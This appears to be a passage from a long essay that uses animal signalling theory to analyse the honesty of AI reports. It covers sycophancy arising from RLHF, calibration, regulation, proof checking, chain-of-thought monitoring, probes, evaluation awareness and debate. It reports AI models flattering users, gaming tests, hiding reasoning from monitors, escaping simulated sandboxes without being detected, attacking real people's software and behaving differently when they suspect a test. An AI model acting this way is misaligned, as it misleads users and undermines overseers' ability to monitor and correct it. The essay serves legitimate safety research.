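The answer depends partly on how developers find faults. Suppose users receive 100,000 reports a day, and any model version may have a fault that makes an extra 5% of its reports false. If everyone uses one version, a fault adds 5,000 false reports a day. If five versions each produce a fifth of the reports, a fault in one adds 1,000 a day, but faults are five times as common because any of the five could have one.

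| When the developer corrects the fault | False reports per fault, one version | False reports per fault, five versions | Expected total with five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10,000 false reports | 10,000 | 10,000 | Five times as many as with one |
| After 30 days | 150,000 | 30,000 | The same as with one |

Using copies of one version reduces expected harm if heavy use exposes faults sooner. If the developer finds faults only at a monthly audit, the expected harm is the same with one version or five, but with one version it comes all at once. This calculation leaves out checking by other models. If the other versions caught half of a faulty version's false reports before anyone relied on them, and copies of the same version caught none of each other's, five versions would cause half the expected harm of one under the monthly audit.

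Incident records could show whether developers correct faults sooner in heavily used versions. To test how copying affects checking, researchers could collect false reports from one model, mix them with true ones, and give them to a copy of that model, a leading model from another company and a smaller open model. If the copy caught as many false reports as the others did, copying would do little damage to checking. The small model is worth including because Hossain and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, the correlation between a leading model's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07, compared with 0.42 between leading models from different companies. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so one of them might catch false reports that a copy would miss but also reject many true ones.

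## Human receivers and their institutions

If copies of a model miss one another's false reports, people have to catch them. Wild dogs' response to stotting evolved alongside it over many generations. Engineers meet a new model every few months, so they have had no time to evolve a response to its reports. But they can learn from a week of bad experience, compare notes with colleagues, read the code and take legal action.

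A person working alone is slow to learn how reliable a model's reports are. Suppose an engineer checks two reports a week for twelve weeks, after which the developer replaces the model. If 5% of the model's reports are false, she has a 29% chance of finding no false ones. Ten engineers who each check 24 reports and pool their results should find about twelve false ones. Most of what keeps human speech honest also depends on people acting together.

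### How cheap words stay fairly honest

A false statement is as easy to say as a true one, yet people rely on what strangers and sellers tell them. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) explain this in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* by comparing peacocks with sparrows. A male sparrow's black throat patch signals how well he fights and takes almost nothing to grow. A rival can test the signal at once by starting a fight, and sparrows attack birds that fight worse than their patches suggest. A peahen can't test a peacock's train this way, because a male's genetic quality shows only later, in his chicks. Where receivers can check a signal and punish a false one, the punishment deters cheating even if the signal itself takes nothing to produce.

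Tibbetts and Dale (2004) tested this idea on paper wasps. They altered some wasps' facial markings with paint and staged contests between strangers. Winners were considerably more aggressive toward losers with altered markings than toward losers with unaltered ones.

Penalties from receivers suit language especially well. Lachmann and his co-authors imagine a person asking a relative for food with six words: goat, rabbit, apple, one, two and three. If the effort of speaking kept requests honest, "two" would have to be hard enough to say to deter anyone who needed one goat from asking for two. It would then be too hard to say for anyone who wanted two apples. A listener who punishes false requests can penalise the whole sentence, so the individual words can stay easy to say.

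Listeners also punish selectively. If a dealer says a car gets 30 miles per gallon and it gets 20, the buyer may sue or warn others. If the dealer says 10, the buyer is unlikely to complain, although the claim is just as false. Lachmann and colleagues predict that people will use signals that take little effort or few resources when their interests coincide or the listener can verify the claim. They expect signals that take more effort or resources in one-off encounters, for claims nobody can verify, and when the gain from lying exceeds any penalty. They call their account of language a sketch, and it does not explain why listeners punish, since retaliating takes effort and much of the benefit goes to the liar's future listeners.

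Gossip makes it easier to punish liars. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, points out that gossip can damage a liar's standing with people who never heard the lie. Speakers can also choose how much of their reputation to stake on a claim. Saying "certainly" persuades more than saying "maybe", but it damages the speaker's reputation more if the claim is wrong.

Some of these penalties weaken online. Reposting a rumour takes one click, and the person who reposts it can deny having endorsed it. When an interviewer challenged Donald Trump about sharing invented crime statistics, Trump replied, "All it was is a retweet. It wasn't from me." Marsili doesn't measure how much misinformation this deniability causes, and cites estimates that fake news makes up between 1% and 19.4% of the news people consume. Deniability plausibly contributes to misinformation, but the range is too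 wide to show how much.

AI reports often come with a similar excuse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT displays a warning to users that it can make mistakes.

### Which penalties reach an AI system

Most human penalties affect an AI system only if its developer passes them on.

| Response to a false statement | Effect on a person | Effect on an AI system |
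|---|---|---|
| Anger | Immediate embarrassment or fear | None after the conversation, unless the developer trains on it |
| Disbelief | Loss of influence | May frustrate a learned goal, but often only until the session ends |
| Gossip | Distrust from strangers | Fewer customers for the developer |
| Dismissal | Loss of income | The customer stops using the model |
| Lawsuit or fine | Loss of money, sometimes of liberty | A payment by the developer or the company using the model |

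When a copy of an AI model will never deal with the same engineer again, saying "certainly" has the same consequences for it as saying "maybe", unless training scored either word higher when it was justified.

When a user gives an answer a thumbs-up and the developer trains the model on that rating, the receiver's response changes the sender's later answers. Ratings could penalise false reports, but only if raters recognise them as false.

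### When receivers' weaknesses train the sender

Males of one species of water mite tremble their legs at about the frequency of the small crustaceans that females eat. The biologist Heather Proctor found in 1991 that hungry females were more likely to grab a trembling male. Biologists call such a pre-existing tendency a sensory bias. Females need the response to catch food, so they can't easily lose it, and trembling can work even if it reveals little about the male.

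Agreement may affect people similarly. When a knowledgeable friend agrees with you, that is usually some evidence you're right, but a chatbot can agree without knowing the subject. Male mites took many generations to match the females' bias, while a developer can train a model to match a human bias in one run, by recording which answers people like and rewarding similar ones. The people who rate the answers may never be harmed by the flattery they reward.

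Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their preferences. Consider pairs in which one answer endorses a user's false belief and the other corrects it. Let *P* be the probability that a rater prefers the endorsement. In the standard model, endorsements earn more reward on average than corrections if

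average of ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) > 0

Light training on that reward then makes endorsements more common. Here the raters reward the agreement itself, whereas in the earlier arithmetic experiment agreement spread because it correlated with correct answers.

The formula gives strong preferences extra weight. Suppose raters choose the endorsement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 5% of the time in the tenth, where the mistake is obvious. The average log-odds are −0.11, so training reduces flattery even though raters slightly prefer it in most pairs. If the 55% rises to 60%, the average becomes 0.07 and training increases flattery. Strong rejections of flattery in a few pairs can therefore protect users, provided that raters notice the mistakes.

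Researchers tested how often reward models favour answers that endorse a user's wrong belief. They added such beliefs to factual questions and, for each prompt, generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

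*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether human raters prefer agreement, using a language model to grade answers in three collections of human ratings. The table shows how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
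|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Raters' overall preference for agreement is weak, and ties were the most common result in every collection. Much of the preference also appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. These figures are evidence against the simple explanation that models learn flattery from raters who love it. But a model trained on many correct users may still learn to agree with users whether or not they are right.

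The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is the worrying one. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such raters favour agreement more because they hold the misconception themselves. The collections differ in too many other ways to settle this. A fair test would have the person who wrote the question and a stranger judge the same pairs of answers.

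In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users noticed the flattery and complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The receivers did correct the sender, but only after their own approval had helped make it more sycophantic.

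Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than with instructions that played those values down. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to cause trouble, so the result shows a possible effect rather than a typical one.

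Shapira and his co-authors propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. The developer would need a program that reliably recognises endorsement, including endorsement through selective emphasis, and training might produce endorsements that the program misses.

### What flattery does to people

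*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. Those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

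Another experiment varied whether participants thought a reply came from a person or an AI. They reported trusting the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced their judgement just as much. This is a problem for any account in which distrust keeps senders honest, because distrust would have to weaken the receiver's reaction, as it does when a jay distrusts a call.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that flattery can mislead even a perfectly logical person without any false statements. The study's 557 participants had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was "even numbers", but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". A chatbot then showed them more sequences that fitted the rule.

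Suppose the numbers go up to 20 and don't repeat. Of the 720 possible sequences of three even numbers, 8 go up by two. If the chatbot picks at random from sequences that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 is 90 times more likely under the narrow rule (even numbers going up by two) than under the broad one (any even numbers), so it is excellent evidence for the narrow rule. If the chatbot picks 8-10-12 because the user has just guessed the narrow rule, it is no evidence for that guess. A user who doesn't know how the chatbot chooses its examples will become more confident without getting closer to the truth.

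| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had no instruction to flatter, but its effect was statistically equivalent to that of the confirming chatbot. The task was abstract and the stakes were low, so the result may not apply to beliefs that matter to people. It still shows a weakness in judging AI reports one at a time, since every sequence the default chatbot chose could fit the rule and still leave the user worse informed.

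In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report much more encouraging results. They gave 1,500 people a range of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Each participant stated an initial leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet compared with people who didn't use the AI, those who did moved away from their leanings, which narrowed the gap between opposed groups by 0.22 standard deviations. They also did better on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the AI would widen the gap.

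These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and her co-authors compared a flattering AI with a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering AI with no AI. Flattery can make advice worse and still leave it better than no advice. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their AI more flattering still, the benefit shrank, but the advice did not leave people further apart than they were without it. The ordinary AI's advice was, on average, an honest signal in the biologist's sense, since people did better by heeding it.

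Their participants also liked the more flattering version less, whereas those in the study by Cheng and colleagues preferred flattery to disapproval. People may therefore want some validation but not an unlimited amount. If so, competition for users would keep models mildly sycophantic rather than make them extremely so.

Mild flattery may also be the hardest to notice. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who know that a chatbot may be sycophantic and estimate how sycophantic it is as they talk. These users become confident in false beliefs less often than unsuspecting users do, and they quickly detect a chatbot that always flatters them. But sycophantic errors still mislead them more often than errors unrelated to their own views.

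### Can people tell when to trust an answer?

Stated confidence would help people decide which answers to check if models were right about 90% of the time when they claimed to be 90% sure. But in a preregistered test of commercially available models, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, as people's confidence does.

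Seeing a model's confidence can make people overconfident too. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 people completed a question-answering experiment. After giving their own answer, some saw only a model's answer, and others saw both its answer and how confident it was.

| What they saw | Accuracy, before and after | Confidence, before and after | Confidence minus accuracy, before and after |
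|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 3.7 → 8.7 points |
| Answer and confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 6.1 → 14.6 points |

The model helped both groups, but their confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy. Seeing the model's stated confidence made them a good deal more certain but only slightly more accurate.

Long explanations have a similar effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments in which Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations that 301 people saw with a model's answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct. People can also trust AI too little. The same paper cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

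Raters may be partly responsible for models' overconfidence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites work by Zhou and colleagues that attributes some of it to training on human preferences, because people prefer answers that sound certain. A person who is often certain and wrong eventually loses credibility, but raters can reward a model for sounding certain before anyone discovers that it was wrong.

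### Stricter standards for machines

If individuals judge AI reports poorly, institutions could judge them instead. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues that society should hold AI systems to a higher standard of truthfulness than people. Penalties for human lies often depend on showing intent to deceive, a test that is hard to apply to an AI system, and an AI system can't be held personally liable as an employee can. Strict rules would also do less harm when applied to AI systems. People have an interest in being free to tell some lies, and punishing them harshly for every slip would be cruel. An AI system's freedom to lie deserves less protection, and its statements are easier to monitor.

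"Truthful AI" defines honesty as saying what one believes, and truthfulness as saying what is true. It argues for regulating truthfulness, partly because a system under strong pressure to make convenient false statements might come to believe them, and would then pass any test of honesty. Since nobody can be right about everything, the paper proposes a ban on "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

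To enforce this, certification bodies would test systems before and after release, and adjudication bodies would rule on statements that someone had challenged. A certifier could give a coding agent jobs whose outcomes the certifier knew and count the agent's false claims of success. If the agent made none in 300 jobs, the certifier could be about 95% confident that the agent's rate of false claims on similar jobs was below 1%. If an engineer complained about a report, an adjudicator could compare it with the agent's log.

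The danger is that whoever decides what counts as true gains political power, so Evans and his co-authors would aim the rules at egregious falsehoods rather than contested opinions. Reports about work are a good place to start, because a log can often show whether the tests passed, and few people have a political interest in the answer.

The standard may also excuse a falsehood based on a misconception that leading models share, since other systems of the time would have made the same error. Because the standard covers only false statements, it does little about omissions, such as when an agent deletes files and doesn't mention it.

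### The law at the end of 2026

American laws on the most advanced models mainly require developers to disclose information, and they don't adopt this standard. The table draws on *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and, for Illinois, on *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

| Law | In force from | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
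| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, undergo annual independent audits |

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke it, and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An agent's false report to an engineer that the tests pass is far below this threshold.

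Compulsory incident reporting works like gossip, because officials learn about failures that the developer might prefer to keep quiet. But a developer can report only the deception it discovers. Audits can check whether a company follows its published safety framework, which is cheap talk until someone does.

Consumer-protection law comes closer to everyday reports. A 1983 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement treats a company's claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company did not intend to deceive. This standard is close to a functional definition of deception and, unlike the rule in *Truthful AI*, it covers omissions.

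CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same month (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. These cases could make developers more careful about what their models say, but they are largely about what the company told the public.

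In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger several hundred dollars in compensation because its website's chatbot had given the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions.

### From a penalty to a different report

Other wasps attack a wasp that wears a false badge, but a fine for a model's false reports falls on its developer. The fine changes what the model reports only if several other things also happen.

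| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Someone discovers that a report was false | Nobody checks, or the fault looks like bad luck |
| That person complains | Complaining takes hours and mostly helps other users |
| The complaint leads to a penalty | No law covers the harm, or a contract leaves the risk with the user |
| The penalty outweighs what the developer gains from false reports | The developer pays and carries on |
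| The developer changes how it trains the model | It adds a warning instead |
| Training makes the reports more accurate | Graders can't recognise false reports, or the improvement doesn't carry over to real work |

If each step succeeded 70% of the time, the whole chain would succeed about 12% of the time. When a model is widely used, the first two steps have many chances to succeed, because thousands of people may receive the same kind of false report and only a few need to complain. But all the complaints depend on the same later steps. If the law doesn't cover the harm, more complaints won't lead to more penalties.

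The second step raises a question that Lachmann and his co-authors left open, which is why anyone should bother to punish. Hila describes a similar problem with checking. Relying on AI without verifying its work may suit each user, but if everyone does it, shared standards of evidence decline and everyone is worse off. Hila argues that institutional norms can help by committing users to better practice. For instance, an employer could make complaining part of the job by requiring engineers to record every false report they find.

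At the fifth step, developers may prefer changes that reduce complaints without making reports more informative. Users complain about false claims of success far more than about false admissions of failure. A developer that trained on complaints alone might teach its agent to add "this may contain errors" to everything. Nobody could then accuse the agent of overstating its success, but the result would be a pooling equilibrium, in which good and bad work carry the same label. To prevent this, a regulator would have to penalise needless warnings as well as false assurances, and would need to know how often the work was sound.

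Researchers could use the new laws to test whether penalties on developers reduce false reports by their models. They could give the same coding jobs to models from developers above and below the laws' size thresholds, before and after the Illinois audits begin in 2028, and compare changes in the rates of false reports. If the rates fell only for models from the covered developers, the penalties would probably have changed how those models report. If those developers published more documents but their models misreported just as often, the penalties would have failed to influence how the models were trained.

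## Reports that are hard to fake or can be checked

Penalties for false reports work only if someone notices that a report is false. An index, such as the movement of a spider's web, avoids this problem because it is hard to fake. To find out whether AI systems have indices, we can ask whether a dishonest sender could produce each candidate signal.

### Proofs that a machine can check

The clearest example is a mathematical proof written for a proof checker, a program such as Lean that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions and axioms. The check doesn't depend on the author's honesty. To get a false theorem accepted, an author would have to find a fault in the checker or slip in an extra axiom, and a checker can list the axioms a proof uses.

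On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator moves the points of a space in a regular way, and an invariant subspace is a part of the space that the operator maps into itself, as a rotation does with its axis. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. The paper proves that some do not by constructing an operator with no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed proof checkers.

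A mathematician who trusts neither Claude nor Anthropic can run a proof checker herself, but she still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians meant. If it left out the word "infinite-dimensional", any operator on a one-dimensional space would count as a counterexample, because such a space has no subspaces except zero and itself. The checker would correctly accept a proof of this, but the proof would not solve the intended problem.

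Experts would spot that omission because the problem is famous and takes one sentence to state. A similar slip in a long chain of new definitions could go unnoticed, so a dishonest author who can't fake an accepted proof can still prove something other than what the reader wanted. But the reader has to judge only the statement and its definitions, which are often much shorter than the proof.

### What rerunning the tests establishes

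The engineer can also check her coding agent's claim that the tests pass by rerunning them on her own machine. She uses a copy of the tests from before the agent started, in case it edited them. If they pass, she no longer has to take the agent's word for it. But this verifies only that the tests pass, not that the software works, which is what she wanted to know.

Suppose the agent does sound work on 60 of every 100 jobs, and the tests catch 30 of the 40 failures. Then 70 jobs pass, and 86% of those are sound. Now suppose training has rewarded the agent for passing tests like these, so most of its remaining failures get past them. If the tests catch only 10 of the 40 failures, 90 jobs pass and only 67% of those are sound, though the engineer sees the same passing tests in both cases.

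Programmers can sometimes replace tests with a proof that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page says that language models are making this feasible at a much larger scale. But the specification can still be wrong. If it requires only that a sorting program return names in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

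### Written reasoning as a weakening index

Much of what the engineer wants to know can't be proved, including whether the agent has left something out. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and developers often have another model check it for signs of misbehaviour. The chain of thought was close to an index while models needed to write to solve hard problems, because a model that couldn't plan a complicated deception without writing had to include the plan in its reasoning. Smith and colleagues observed in 2025 that the most sophisticated deception they knew of in language models still relied on written reasoning.

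Models now need to write out less of their reasoning to solve hard problems, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives its main figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Models that AISI had tested earlier could do this only for problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching.

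A monitor can watch what an agent does instead of what it writes, but this has become less reliable too. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the 45% figure doesn't describe ordinary use. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. These figures come from *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report in which Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening, some faster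 than they expected.

### Measuring a model's internal activity

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each fragment of text it processes, and uses them to choose the next fragment. A classifier on activations, often called a probe, is a formula that sorts these lists into two groups. Researchers collect activations from statements they have labelled honest or deceptive, then fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high for deceptive statements and low for honest ones.

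Suppose each list had only two numbers, usually near (1, 4) for honest statements and (4, 1) for deceptive ones. Weights of 1 and −1 give sums of −3 and 3. A new statement with activations of (3, 2) scores 1, so a probe that flags anything above zero would flag it. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but a simple probe does the same arithmetic.

A dishonest model can't choose its activations as easily as it chooses its words. If it words its report to hide a failed test, its activations probably represent the failure somewhere. But that representation need not take the form that the probe recognises. The probe relies on a correlation in a set of examples, so it resembles the red deer's roar, which indicates strength only because long necks usually go with strong stags. The probe also can't catch honest mistakes, because an agent that is unaware of a fault in its software has no knowledge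 of it for the probe to find.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models game their scoring instead of doing the task, and describes probes that detect it in real time. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. This doesn't directly require the description to be accurate or even readable, so the team checked its findings with other methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

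Anthropic now uses this kind of work in production, where it runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Its interpretability team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) explains that the team had turned from trying to understand neural networks completely to uses that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

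Even an accurate detector would need other checks, because deliberate falsehoods may be rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 reports is deliberately false, and a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of honest reports. Out of 100,000 reports, it would flag 95 false ones and 999 honest ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. Such flags are a good way to choose which reports a person should read, but a poor reason to retrain or withdraw a model.

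### Why lie detectors are hard to test

To know that a detector catches 95% of lies, researchers need examples they can confidently call lies. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough of them. Their concern is planned deception rather than habit, and many existing tests may contain neither.

In one test, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents after a security incident, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. The benchmark counts a reassuring answer as dishonest. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one, but it also described the agent's posture and facial expression, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the model treated the exchange as fiction, it may not have been trying to deceive anyone. A detector that did not flag the answer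 would then be right, but the benchmark would count this as a failure.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. A researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie might therefore be labelling a sincere mistake. In another case, a user asked Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help to build a weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a liar wouldn't normally do.

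Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by using cases in which the model writes that it intends to deceive. But a detector that does well on those cases may only have learned to recognise text about deception. It could then miss deception that the model doesn't write about, which is where a detector would be most useful.

These objections are strongest when the aim is to detect intent. For reports about work, the biologists' definition makes labelling easier because it doesn't require deciding what the agent meant. A developer can give an agent jobs whose outcomes the developer can check, find which of its favourable reports are false, and test whether a probe separates them from the true ones. The probe would still group lies with honest mistakes, and a good result would apply only to false reports like those in the sample.

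### Training against a measurement

If a breeder who wants strong stags keeps only those with the deepest roars, the breeder will get stags with long necks, which deepen the roar, but not necessarily strong stags. Breeding this way removes the loss that deters stags from bluffing in the wild, and so removes the reason to treat a deep roar as evidence of strength.

When a developer lowers a model's score every time a probe flags its output, training favours any change that prevents flags. The model could become honest, or it could come to represent falsehoods in a way the probe doesn't detect. Both changes avoid the penalty, which is why the lie detector in Cundy and Gleave's experiment made some models honest and others evasive.

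Developers can keep a probe out of training and use it only to inspect finished models. This is much safer, but discarding models that fail the inspection is also a form of selection. Suppose a developer trains ten dishonest models in turn, and each has a 10% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 65%, and the developer may release that one with too much confidence in its honesty.

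A model may learn to game a measurement from descriptions of it, without encountering the measurement itself during training. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june* describes a finding that training data about monitors or evaluation design led models to evade monitors and score as safer on benchmarks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that training pressure on written reasoning could also undermine its value for monitoring, and suggests that evaluators test whether the reasoning is still a reliable sign of harmful behaviour.

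Proof checkers remain much more reliable when models are trained against them. Training a model to satisfy Lean can make it prove more theorems, but it can't make a conclusion follow from axioms that don't imply it. If the model also chooses which statements to prove, training will favour easy ones, so someone still has to read the statements.

### When the model suspects a test

Developers also judge models by how they behave in tests. This evidence depends on the assumption that a dishonest model would sometimes fail. Suppose a model is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, an honest model passes a test 98% of the time, and a dishonest one passes 50% of the time. A pass raises the probability that the model is honest from 50% to 66%. If the dishonest model usually recognises the test and so passes 95% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 51%.

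Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, AISI ran a test in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Evaluators running that test therefore can't assume the model took the situation at face value. But the result doesn't show that the model concluded it was in a test, that it behaved differently because it had considered the question, or that it can tell tests from real work. If it considered the question just as often in ordinary use, the 96% rate would be no evidence that it can tell the two apart.

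Other research suggests that models can tell tests from real use fairly well. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to classify 746 records as one or the other. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than that company's older ones. However, the models were asked to classify the records, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it.

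The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. When researchers found the pattern in its activations that goes with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model worked, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. The two results are compatible if models don't always mention the suspicions that affect them.

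Anthropic used internal readouts from Mythos 5.2 to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company said little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better, but it may also misbehave because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters.

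The excuse that a model thought its situation was simulated shouldn't reassure anyone. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

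Good behaviour deserves less weight when a model suspects it is being tested, and at least one evaluator, the receiver in signalling terms, has stopped responding to this signal. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in an evaluation.

### Debate

Checking takes less work if someone who wants to find a mistake shows you where to look. Suppose an agent says it has moved 1,000 customer records to a new database without losing any, but it has lost one. An engineer who checks 20 records at random has a 2% chance of noticing the loss. A second AI system that has found the loss only has to name the missing record, and if the agent's report were true, there would be no missing record to name.

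*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Each system earns reward by winning. If defending a lie is harder than refuting one, as the paper assumes, the best strategy is to tell the truth. In signalling terms, debate would then create a differential trade-off, because a false answer would be harder to win with than a true one.

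*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving et al., 2018) describes an experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate between language models. The judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read, while the debaters could quote from the text and a program confirmed that the quotations were real. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for judges that were language models.

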